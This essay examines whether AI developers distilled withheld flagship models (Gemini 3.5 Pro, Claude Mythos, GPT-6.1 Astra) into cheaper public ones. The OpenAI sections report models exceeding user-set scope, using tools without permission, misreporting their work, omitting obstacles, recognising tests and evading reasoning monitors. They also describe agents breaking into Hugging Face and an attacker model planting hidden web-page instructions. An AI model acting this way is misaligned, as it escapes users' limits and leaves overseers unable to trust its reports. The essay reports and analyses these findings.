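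On 21 July Google released three smaller models instead of 3.5 Pro: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber (Park, 2026, *Google Drops Three Gemini Models, But 3.5 Pro Is Still MIA*). Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a coding test, compared with 37% for 3.5 Flash, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026, *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro*). Its output price was $7.50 per million tokens, down from $9 for 3.5 Flash. Google released 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash by September, but still had not released a new Pro model.

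SemiAnalysis reported in August that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google confirmed in September that it no longer planned to release the model, as The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports. Unlike with Claude 3.5 Opus, the developer confirmed SemiAnalysis's claim within weeks. This is some evidence that the firm is reliable, although a claim that a company has dropped a product is easier to get right than one about how it trained another.

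There is little public information about why the model was cancelled. Bloomberg, not Google, attributed the cancellation to weak coding. That explanation fits Google's position that summer, when SemiAnalysis ranked it eighth among AI developers on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmarks. Google had a strong commercial reason to release a much better model if it had one, so the gap between its best finished model and its best public one was probably small.

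### Whether 3.5 Pro taught Flash

There is no public evidence that 3.5 Pro was distilled into any version of Flash. The dates make it possible, since Google expected to release 3.5 Pro a month after 3.5 Flash, so a version of the Pro model very likely existed while Flash was in training. At the Flash launch, Vinyals spoke of packing "the intelligence of the Pro model back into Flash", but he was describing a pattern going back to Gemini 1.0 and did not say which Pro model he meant.

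Bloomberg's account suggests that 3.5 Pro was not an ideal teacher for 3.5 Flash. Vinyals said 3.5 Flash was mainly a coding release, and 3.5 Pro reportedly disappointed at coding. 3.5 Pro might still have been better at coding than Flash without being good enough for Google to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google could also have used it to train Flash in other subjects or to judge answers.

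The restart doesn't settle the question for the summer releases either. If Google started again from scratch in July, the new model had little time to serve as a teacher for 3.6 Flash, which came out the same month, though an earlier version could have. A simpler explanation is that 3.6 Flash was an update of 3.5 Flash with better post-training, which can add 12 points on a coding test without a new teacher model. InternetUA reports that Google built 3.6 Flash around developer feedback.

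### Gemini 4 and access to Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to members of its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that under Fairwind, Google vets organisations such as cybersecurity companies, restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell that access. Google kept testing the model during this limited release, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

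The restriction lasted two weeks. On 14 October Google opened Argon to developers through its paid API and to its Pro and Ultra subscribers, but not to free users, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Fairwind members kept access to a version with specialised cybersecurity abilities that ordinary customers can't use.

Google repeated the sequence with Gemini 4 Carbon, which went to selected cyber defenders on 28 October. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*, Pichai wrote that Google would "roll it out gradually + responsibly", as it had with Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

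Google's stated reason for these delays was security, not cost. It charged the same price for Argon and Carbon, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November and double that afterwards. InternetUA reports that in July Google had also restricted a smaller model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and selected partners, because attackers could use it to find weaknesses in software.

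Google then released two more Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Neon. Hydrogen seems to have taken over Flash's role. Willison (2026) reports that it costs the same as 3.6 Flash, serves free users and will power the AI features in Google Search. He also found that the chart Google published with Neon on 18 November compared Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen but not Argon. Argon had been the restricted flagship seven weeks earlier, and Willison doesn't report that Google had withdrawn it.

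There is no public evidence that Google distilled the other two models from Argon or Carbon. Google suggests that customers use the large models, Carbon and Argon, to design software and Hydrogen to write it, but this advice is only about using the finished models.

### The argument from release dates

One argument against the idea that Flash models are distilled directly from Pro models relies on release dates. If a developer can distil a new large model cheaply, it should release the small version soon afterwards, while the large one still leads its rivals. Small models that appear at irregular intervals may come from separate training runs on similar data. The argument's second step is that a developer would have little reason to hold back a large model good enough to teach a smaller one, because showing off its best model is so valuable.

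Google's 2026 releases look irregular enough to support the argument.

| Model | Restricted release | Paid or public release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | none | May |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | none | promised for June, cancelled by September |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | none | 21 July |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | none | August |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | none | by September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 14 October |
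| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | none | between 10 and 18 November |
| Gemini 4 Neon | none | 18 November |

Four Flash models came out without a new Pro. Hydrogen came out within about a week of Carbon's general release, as expected of a distilled model if the argument is right, but about a month after Argon's general release.

A student can be distilled from a teacher that has not been released, so dating the teacher by its release, as this argument does, is unreliable. Meta, for example, released Maverick while its teacher, Behemoth, was still training. A student may also come out well after its teacher, because it needs its own post-training and safety tests. In the one Gemini pair that Google has confirmed in detail, it distilled 1.5 Flash from 1.5 Pro and announced Flash in May 2024, three months after Pro.

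The second step fails for similar reasons. A large model can be good enough to teach and still be too expensive to serve, too weak in one important subject, or too risky to release without more testing. Google restricted Argon because of that risk, and according to Bloomberg, 3.5 Pro was too weak in one important subject.

Some people who make this argument add that Flash sometimes beats Pro on the same task. In Google's own chart, Neon scores 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and Carbon, which costs more at full price, scores 60. But a student model can outperform its teacher, especially after extra training in a particular subject, so these results don't rule out distillation either.

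Release dates are therefore evidence against only the narrowest version of the claim, that Google finishes and sells a Pro model and then distils it into Flash. Google says that it uses distillation, so the open question for any given Flash model is which model it was distilled from. Release dates can't establish this, because the teacher model may never have been released.

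## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model and said it would not make the model generally available, mainly because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Customers could buy another model of the same class two months later, but Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. By comparison, Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from ordinary customers for only two weeks that autumn.

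### Internal use and Project Glasswing

Early training results suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very strong, so for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's computer systems. Staff received the first early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April, according to its safety report, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

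In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of them in critical infrastructure. Such findings can help defenders fix software or help attackers break in.

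The improvement extended to mathematics as well as security. LLM Stats, a site that tracks models, reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%.

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members maintain important software. LLM Stats counts 12 partner organisations and 40 others that Anthropic had vetted. Apple and NVIDIA were among the partners, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that for most partners, a major attack on their code could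 affect more than 100 million people.

Quartz (2026) reported that partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, though Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The output price was close to the $150 OpenAI had charged for GPT-4.5, which any developer could buy.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public entirely. Behemoth and Claude 3.5 Opus were also kept back, so the claim holds only for models withheld because of what people might do with them. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

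### Fable 5, the first public model of the class

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. According to their *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners.

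Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on every request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

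The safeguards also stopped legitimate work, as Anthropic had warned they would. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, describes one case in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. He asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of his own open-source project, but neither would finish the review, so he used two open-weight models. He complains that such restrictions slow defenders while attackers can use other models. This is a reasonable objection to broad classifiers, but it is weaker against withholding Mythos Preview if the open models could not match its ability to write attacks.

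Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge them separately for it until it had enough computing capacity. Anthropic also required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days to look for misuse.

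Anthropic soon suspended access to both models, which ended those plans. It later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations with the US government's approval and announced that export controls on the model had ended, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. I Like Kill Nerds' *Opus 5 Does Fable 5's Job for Half the Price* (2026) reports that from 20 July, subscribers to the more expensive Max plan could use half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, while Pro subscribers had to buy credits.

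| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners | $25 / $125 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | public | $5 / $25 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | public | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | public | $5 / $25 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | public | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | public | $8 / $40 |
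| Mythos 5.2 | November | vetted organisations | $8 / $40 |

Anthropic kept Fable 5.1's headline price the same but cut the charge for rereading stored text by 75%, which lowered the cost of a typical workload by about a quarter, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1*.

### Whether safety was the real reason

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview because it was concerned about cyberattacks, though its own rules did not require the restriction. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which protections. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even with a general release.

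Cost may also have been a reason. Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber capabilities, which allows for other reasons. In June the company lacked the capacity to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions, and Mythos Preview, at 2.5 times the price, was probably more expensive to run. A general release in April might have been impractical even if the model had been harmless.

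But cost doesn't explain the terms of access. A developer that is short of GPUs can set a high price and let customers decide whether the model is worth it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, without limiting them to one kind of work. The June release is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights and price, so serving costs can't be why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Safety is therefore a well-supported explanation for the restriction on Mythos 5 and the most likely main reason for the one on Mythos Preview.

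### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic claimed in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the model came close to Fable 5's intelligence, and the outside tests reported by The Batch support this. On the July version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 scored 60. On CursorBench, a coding test, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32.

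Part of this parity comes from the safeguards. Artificial Analysis tested the public version of Fable 5, in which Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, so the index understates the underlying model's abilities. Opus 5 also has weaknesses that the index does not show. It recalls fewer facts than Fable 5, and it gave false answers at a rate of 50% on a knowledge test, 14 points worse than Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

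The largest difference is in hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model is better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, which The Batch describes as intentional.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported. The scores below come from the page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

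| Test | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 45.5% | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 62.3% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 42.5% | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 58.7% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| Remote Labor Index (knowledge work) | 21.3% | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 67.7% | 65.6% | 74.2% |
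| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work) | 61.2% | 61.5% | 66.1% |

By Anthropic's own figures, the smaller Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on six of these seven tests and practically ties on the other. About two months later, Fable 5.2 overtook Opus 5.5 on all seven, but Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. It also suggests starting a job with Opus 5.5 and bringing in Fable 5.2 as an "advisor" on the difficult parts, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Customers who do this get some benefit from the large model as they work, whether or not it helped train the small one.

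### Whether a Mythos-class model taught Opus

A cheaper model that nearly matches a recently released expensive one looks like the product of distillation. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 system card that the model was trained partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", which it did not name. This doesn't show that Opus 5 was trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the same phrase appears in the system card for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was more capable than any earlier Claude model, so its synthetic data presumably came from weaker models.

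Anthropic's EU summary of training data for Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), states that "Anthropic models not available on the market" generated some of the synthetic data. Google was less definite about Gemma 4, saying that it "may use" internal models. In the broad sense, distillation includes training on text that another model wrote, so Opus 5 had at least one unreleased teacher.

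The summary doesn't show that the teacher was a Mythos-class model, or that it was larger or better than Opus 5. Mythos Preview could fit the description if a model sold only to vetted partners counts as off the market. An experimental version of an Opus model could also fit, as could a small model that Anthropic built to write one kind of exercise. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in the field for models that Opus 5 depends on.

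Anthropic would have had time to distill Mythos Preview into Opus 5, because it had been using Mythos Preview internally for five months when it released Opus 5. By contrast, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July of distilling Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3, Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute replied that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Anthropic also evidently believes that its models' answers are valuable for training other models, because Fable 5's classifiers send suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8.

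Motive and opportunity are not evidence that Anthropic did it, and the resemblance could have other explanations. Opus 5 came later, with training data collected up to July 2026, and probably benefited from better post-training. Anthropic may have used much of the same data and many of the same exercises for both models. Many of the tests may also not need a very large model, which is how thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, explains the model's strength on practical tasks. Opus 5's weaker recall suggests only that it is smaller than Fable 5.

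The hacking gap doesn't rule out a Mythos-class teacher either, because Anthropic could have left hacking examples out of the training data the teacher wrote. Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's tests also doesn't rule one out, since a student can outperform its teacher.

Mythos 5 is a less obvious candidate for a model distilled from Mythos Preview. It was about as good or slightly better at 40% of the price, and Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for more than three months before Mythos 5 appeared. Anthropic has not said that it distilled one from the other, and a lower profit margin or more efficient serving could explain the price just as well.

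### A withheld model at work

As far as Meta disclosed, Behemoth was used only to train other models, so the public got whatever value it had through Maverick. People were already using Mythos Preview for useful work while Anthropic withheld it from the public. Staff had an early version for six weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic tracked how much it contributed to the company's AI research. Partners then used the model for nine more weeks before the public could buy anything of its class. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May, it acknowledged in the model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic therefore had a substantially better model than the public did for 15 weeks, and it said so publicly for the last nine.

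Internal use can also produce training data. Anthropic disclosed in the EU summary that it may train on data from employees' use of "internal-only model versions". If an internal model writes code or answers questions for staff, some of its output could be used to train a later public model, even if nobody set out to distil it.

Distillation is also less useful when the teacher is dangerous than when it is only expensive to run, because a student that copied everything a dangerous teacher can do would be dangerous too. The developer must therefore leave some abilities out of the student or put safeguards around it. Omitting those abilities from the training data may not be enough, because a student can learn things the data doesn't cover. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the student network could recognise 3s although its training data contained none. Anthropic attributed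 whatever cyber skill Opus 5 had to general improvement, not to training in the subject.

By the autumn, a public model, Opus 5.5, had outscored Mythos 5.1, which only vetted partners could use, on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 then scored 76.3%. Anthropic now requires security teams to apply for the advanced cyber capabilities of Mythos, Opus 5.5 and the still smaller Sonnet 5.5.

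## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Sol

Whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because of what the model did in safety tests. The next day OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it was already selling, at a fifth of the token price. OpenAI held back a model it considered more capable, which is consistent with keeping a teacher model internal and selling its student, but the idea that Sol was distilled from GPT-6.1 Astra is conjecture.

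### The Astra on sale

OpenAI names its models by their place in the range, not by their size. In the summer of 2026 it sold GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most powerful, Terra in the middle, and Luna, the cheapest. With GPT-6 it added Astra above Sol and dropped Terra, so Sol became the middle model, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. Astra is probably larger than Sol, but the evidence is its price, which also reflects demand and profit margins, as GPT-4.5's did.

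OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with 30.3%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

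Astra did less well on broad averages. According to Willison, at launch it scored level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and behind Anthropic's Fable. Its advantage over OpenAI's earlier models was therefore concentrated in certain skills, especially hacking. A cheaper model could come close to Astra on such an index and still lack those skills.

The system card also sets out rules for using Astra inside OpenAI. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the company then tightened its controls. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors every run in which an Astra model uses tools, including the model's written reasoning. An Astra model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes more widely available inside the company as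 a coding agent.

### The cancelled release

Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* summarises why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued a task or used outside tools without permission, which OpenAI calls a problem of "scope authorization". Its explanations of what it had done were also less reliable.

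These faults help explain why OpenAI didn't simply limit the model to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Vetting screens out customers who would misuse a model, but it does much less about a model that oversteps its instructions, because that can happen to honest customers too, and they can't easily correct an agent that misreports its work.

OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible, because the company had little to gain from announcing that its newest model deceived people. It also had a commercial reason to release the model, since Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier and OpenAI's own developer conference was the next day. But the explanation relies on OpenAI's internal tests, which are also the only evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

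Wheatley writes that GPT-6.1 Sol fell just short of "GPT-6.1 Astra" on a test of computer use, which would mean that OpenAI had published a score for the cancelled model. This appears to be a slip, because OpenAI claims that Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra. How close Sol comes to the cancelled model is unknown.

### How close Sol comes

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* reports that paying subscribers could use the upgrade in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and coding, but not yet in ordinary chats. Cached input in the table is text that the service has already processed and stored, such as a long document that an agent consults repeatedly. The last two models came out in November.

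| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

OpenAI ran the tests below, and the figures come from Digital Trends and Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*.

| Test | GPT-6.1 Sol compared with GPT-6 Astra | Sol's cost per task |
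|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | level | about a fifth of Astra's |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 2.1 points behind | about a seventh of Astra's |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research) | behind Astra's 68.1% | $5.47, against $23.80 |
| Safety stress test for computer use | fails 4.3% of the time, against 2.4% | no figure |
| Attempts to get round warnings | 23.5%, against 17.4% | no figure |

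Sol's savings vary by task because its cached input costs a tenth as much as Astra's, while its other tokens cost a fifth as much. If both models used the same number of tokens on OSWorld, a seven-fold saving would mean that cached input made up about 57% of Astra's bill, which is plausible for an agent that rereads its instructions and history at every step. On Terminal-Bench Science, Sol's cost is about 15% higher than a fifth of Astra's, so Sol must have used more tokens.

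Independent figures are similar. Artificial Analysis reportedly scored GPT-6.1 Sol at 52, at an average cost of $0.72 per task, and GPT-6 Astra at 53, at $3.26. Astra therefore cost about 4.5 times as much per task, a slightly smaller ratio than the list prices suggest. The one-point difference in score is small, but the index had also placed Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was never a good measure of what Astra could do that the cheaper models couldn't.

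OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol although it failed both safety tests more often than GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct. OpenAI may have compared each model with its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Sol was much safer than GPT-6 Sol, which had failed the stress test 17.4% of the time and tried to get round warnings 64.4% of the time, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model can also do more damage when it exceeds its permissions, so a failure rate that is acceptable for Sol may not be for Astra.

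### Whether Astra taught Sol

OpenAI promotes Sol with scores and prices, and people who call it a distilled Astra are inferring that from the resemblance. The training section of the GPT-6 Astra system card describes filtered data from diverse sources and reinforcement learning in general terms, but it doesn't name a teacher model, so it neither confirms nor rules out distillation. OpenAI's rules for internal use refer to "Astra-based models", but the phrase could mean different versions of Astra and, like Google's "based on Gemini 3 Pro", doesn't necessarily refer to distillation.

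The timing makes it possible that Astra was the teacher. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to the system card on 22 September and released GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The newer model more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench Science, and scored 6.4 points higher on DeepSWE and seven points higher on OSWorld. A week is too short to pretrain a model, so GPT-6.1 Sol must have been in preparation before GPT-6 Sol appeared. OpenAI most likely gave an existing model more post-training, and a teacher could have helped at that stage. Astra already existed, and OpenAI evidently thinks its models' outputs are valuable for training, because it later strengthened its defences against outsiders distilling its models.

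Ordinary reinforcement learning on better exercises would produce the same pattern. New safety training that OpenAI applied to both models would too, and could explain why Sol's behaviour moved towards Astra's. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and it could have reused any of these for Sol.

Outsiders could look for a link between Sol and Astra by comparing their mistakes. If the two models gave the same unusual wrong answers much more often than unrelated models of similar accuracy, they would probably be linked in some way. But two models from one company share a lot of training data anyway, so it would be hard to tell whether the shared mistakes came from a common teacher model or from that data.

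OpenAI's internal rules would restrict some kinds of teaching more than others. They require monitoring whenever an Astra model uses tools, so monitoring would apply if Astra operated a computer to produce demonstrations for Sol. If Astra only graded Sol's answers or supplied probabilities for existing text, it would use no tools, and most of the rules, as OpenAI words them, would not apply. Distillation is therefore one of the easier ways to benefit from a model whose actions its developer doesn't trust.

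### The shelved model's base

According to one report, OpenAI planned to keep the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra (the network after pretraining but before post-training) for further training. The report deserves less weight than OpenAI's own account of the cancellation, but the plan makes technical sense. Pretraining a model of this class is very expensive, and the faults that OpenAI described probably came from post-training. For example, if the grader in reinforcement learning checks only whether a program runs, an agent that edits a file without permission earns the same reward as one that stays within its limits. Better grading can correct this without a new base model.

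If the report is right, OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra's base only for training, at least for a time. Its role would differ from Behemoth's, however, because continuing to train a base updates its weights, so the base becomes the next model instead of teaching it. The base would be an unreleased teacher only if OpenAI also used its outputs to train another model, such as a new Sol.

### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra. A Romanian news article, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), reports that both models were available to paying subscribers in ChatGPT Work and Codex and to developers through the API. OpenAI put extra filters on some cybersecurity requests and was expanding Daybreak, a programme that gives verified security specialists access with fewer restrictions.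 GPT-6 Astra had remained available in the meantime, so customers went seven weeks without only the improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1.

Seven weeks is too short to pretrain, post-train and test a new flagship from scratch, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably started from a base model that OpenAI already had in September. That could have been the base of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as the report implies, or of GPT-6 Astra. Both models may have had the same base, since OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

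OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by nine points on Terminal-Bench Science, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%, so the new model's score would be about 77%, a little above the 74.6% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2. The new model must also have used fewer tokens, because lower prices can't account for the whole saving. OpenAI cut most of Astra's prices by 20% and the price of cached input by 60%, so even a task that used only cached input would still have cost 40% as much as before.

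OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. It also says that GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, its own test of everyday tasks. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model. So a developer's staff may do much of their daily work with a smaller model that the public can also buy, even when the company has a larger one.

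GPT-6.2 had the same kind of fault that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI evidently judged these problems tolerable with its safeguards in place. thezvi calls OpenAI's extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing" but doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most.

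Both models tend to omit obstacles from their reports. They could have learned this through distillation, if one was trained on the other's reports or both on a third model's. They could also have learned it separately, if the same graders rewarded reports that sounded successful. A developer distilling from a model with this fault can reduce the risk of passing it on by discarding transcripts in which the teacher misreported its work, provided the developer can detect them.

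OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach that level. The phrase "externally released" leaves open that an internal model reached it earlier, and the shelved Astra is an obvious candidate, though OpenAI may only have been choosing its words carefully.

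### Models that attack and models that prove

The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an internal model that helped to train a released one. The internal model, GPT-Red, is an automated attacker that writes prompts meant to make another model break its rules. In a typical attack, a web page that the model has to read contains hidden instructions to do something harmful. OpenAI trains its models against such attacks so that they ignore the instructions and finish the legitimate task. On OpenAI's test of these hidden instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which cuts the number of successful attacks about 18-fold. To check that its models hadn't merely learned to resist one attacker, OpenAI wrote half of the prompts in a related set of tests with an attacker kept out of training.

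GPT-Red is an unreleased teacher in the broad sense that it produces training material and isn't for sale. It has little in common with Behemoth, though, because Astra learns to resist GPT-Red's outputs, not to imitate them. GPT-Red also needs to be good only at attacking, so it could be much smaller than Astra.

OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is a clearer example of a capability that the public couldn't buy. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model. The same model was behind the company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of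 geometric objects.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. This makes the evidence unusually good for an unreleased model, because anyone can check the proofs without access to the model. Nobody outside Meta could check Behemoth's benchmark scores. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

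The manuscripts are weaker evidence of how the model performs in general. They don't show how many problems it failed to solve, how much computation each proof took or how much people helped. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra also helped solve open mathematical problems before its release, so the unreleased model's lead over it is hard to measure. The unreleased model may be related to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the only evidence is that both existed in September.

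Any developer could also train a model on the proofs once OpenAI published them. OpenAI would have the failed attempts too, if it kept them, and these can be just as useful because a model that judges proofs needs examples of bad ones.

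## Why developers hold their largest models back

In all six cases, customers either could not buy the large model or could buy it only temporarily or under restrictions. The stated reasons in the table are those each developer gave publicly, and the press often reported more.

| Developer | Large model | Smaller models it may have taught | Release state | Developer's stated reason | Evidence that it taught them |
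|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | Never released | Still training in April 2025; nothing since | Very strong for Maverick, good for Scout |
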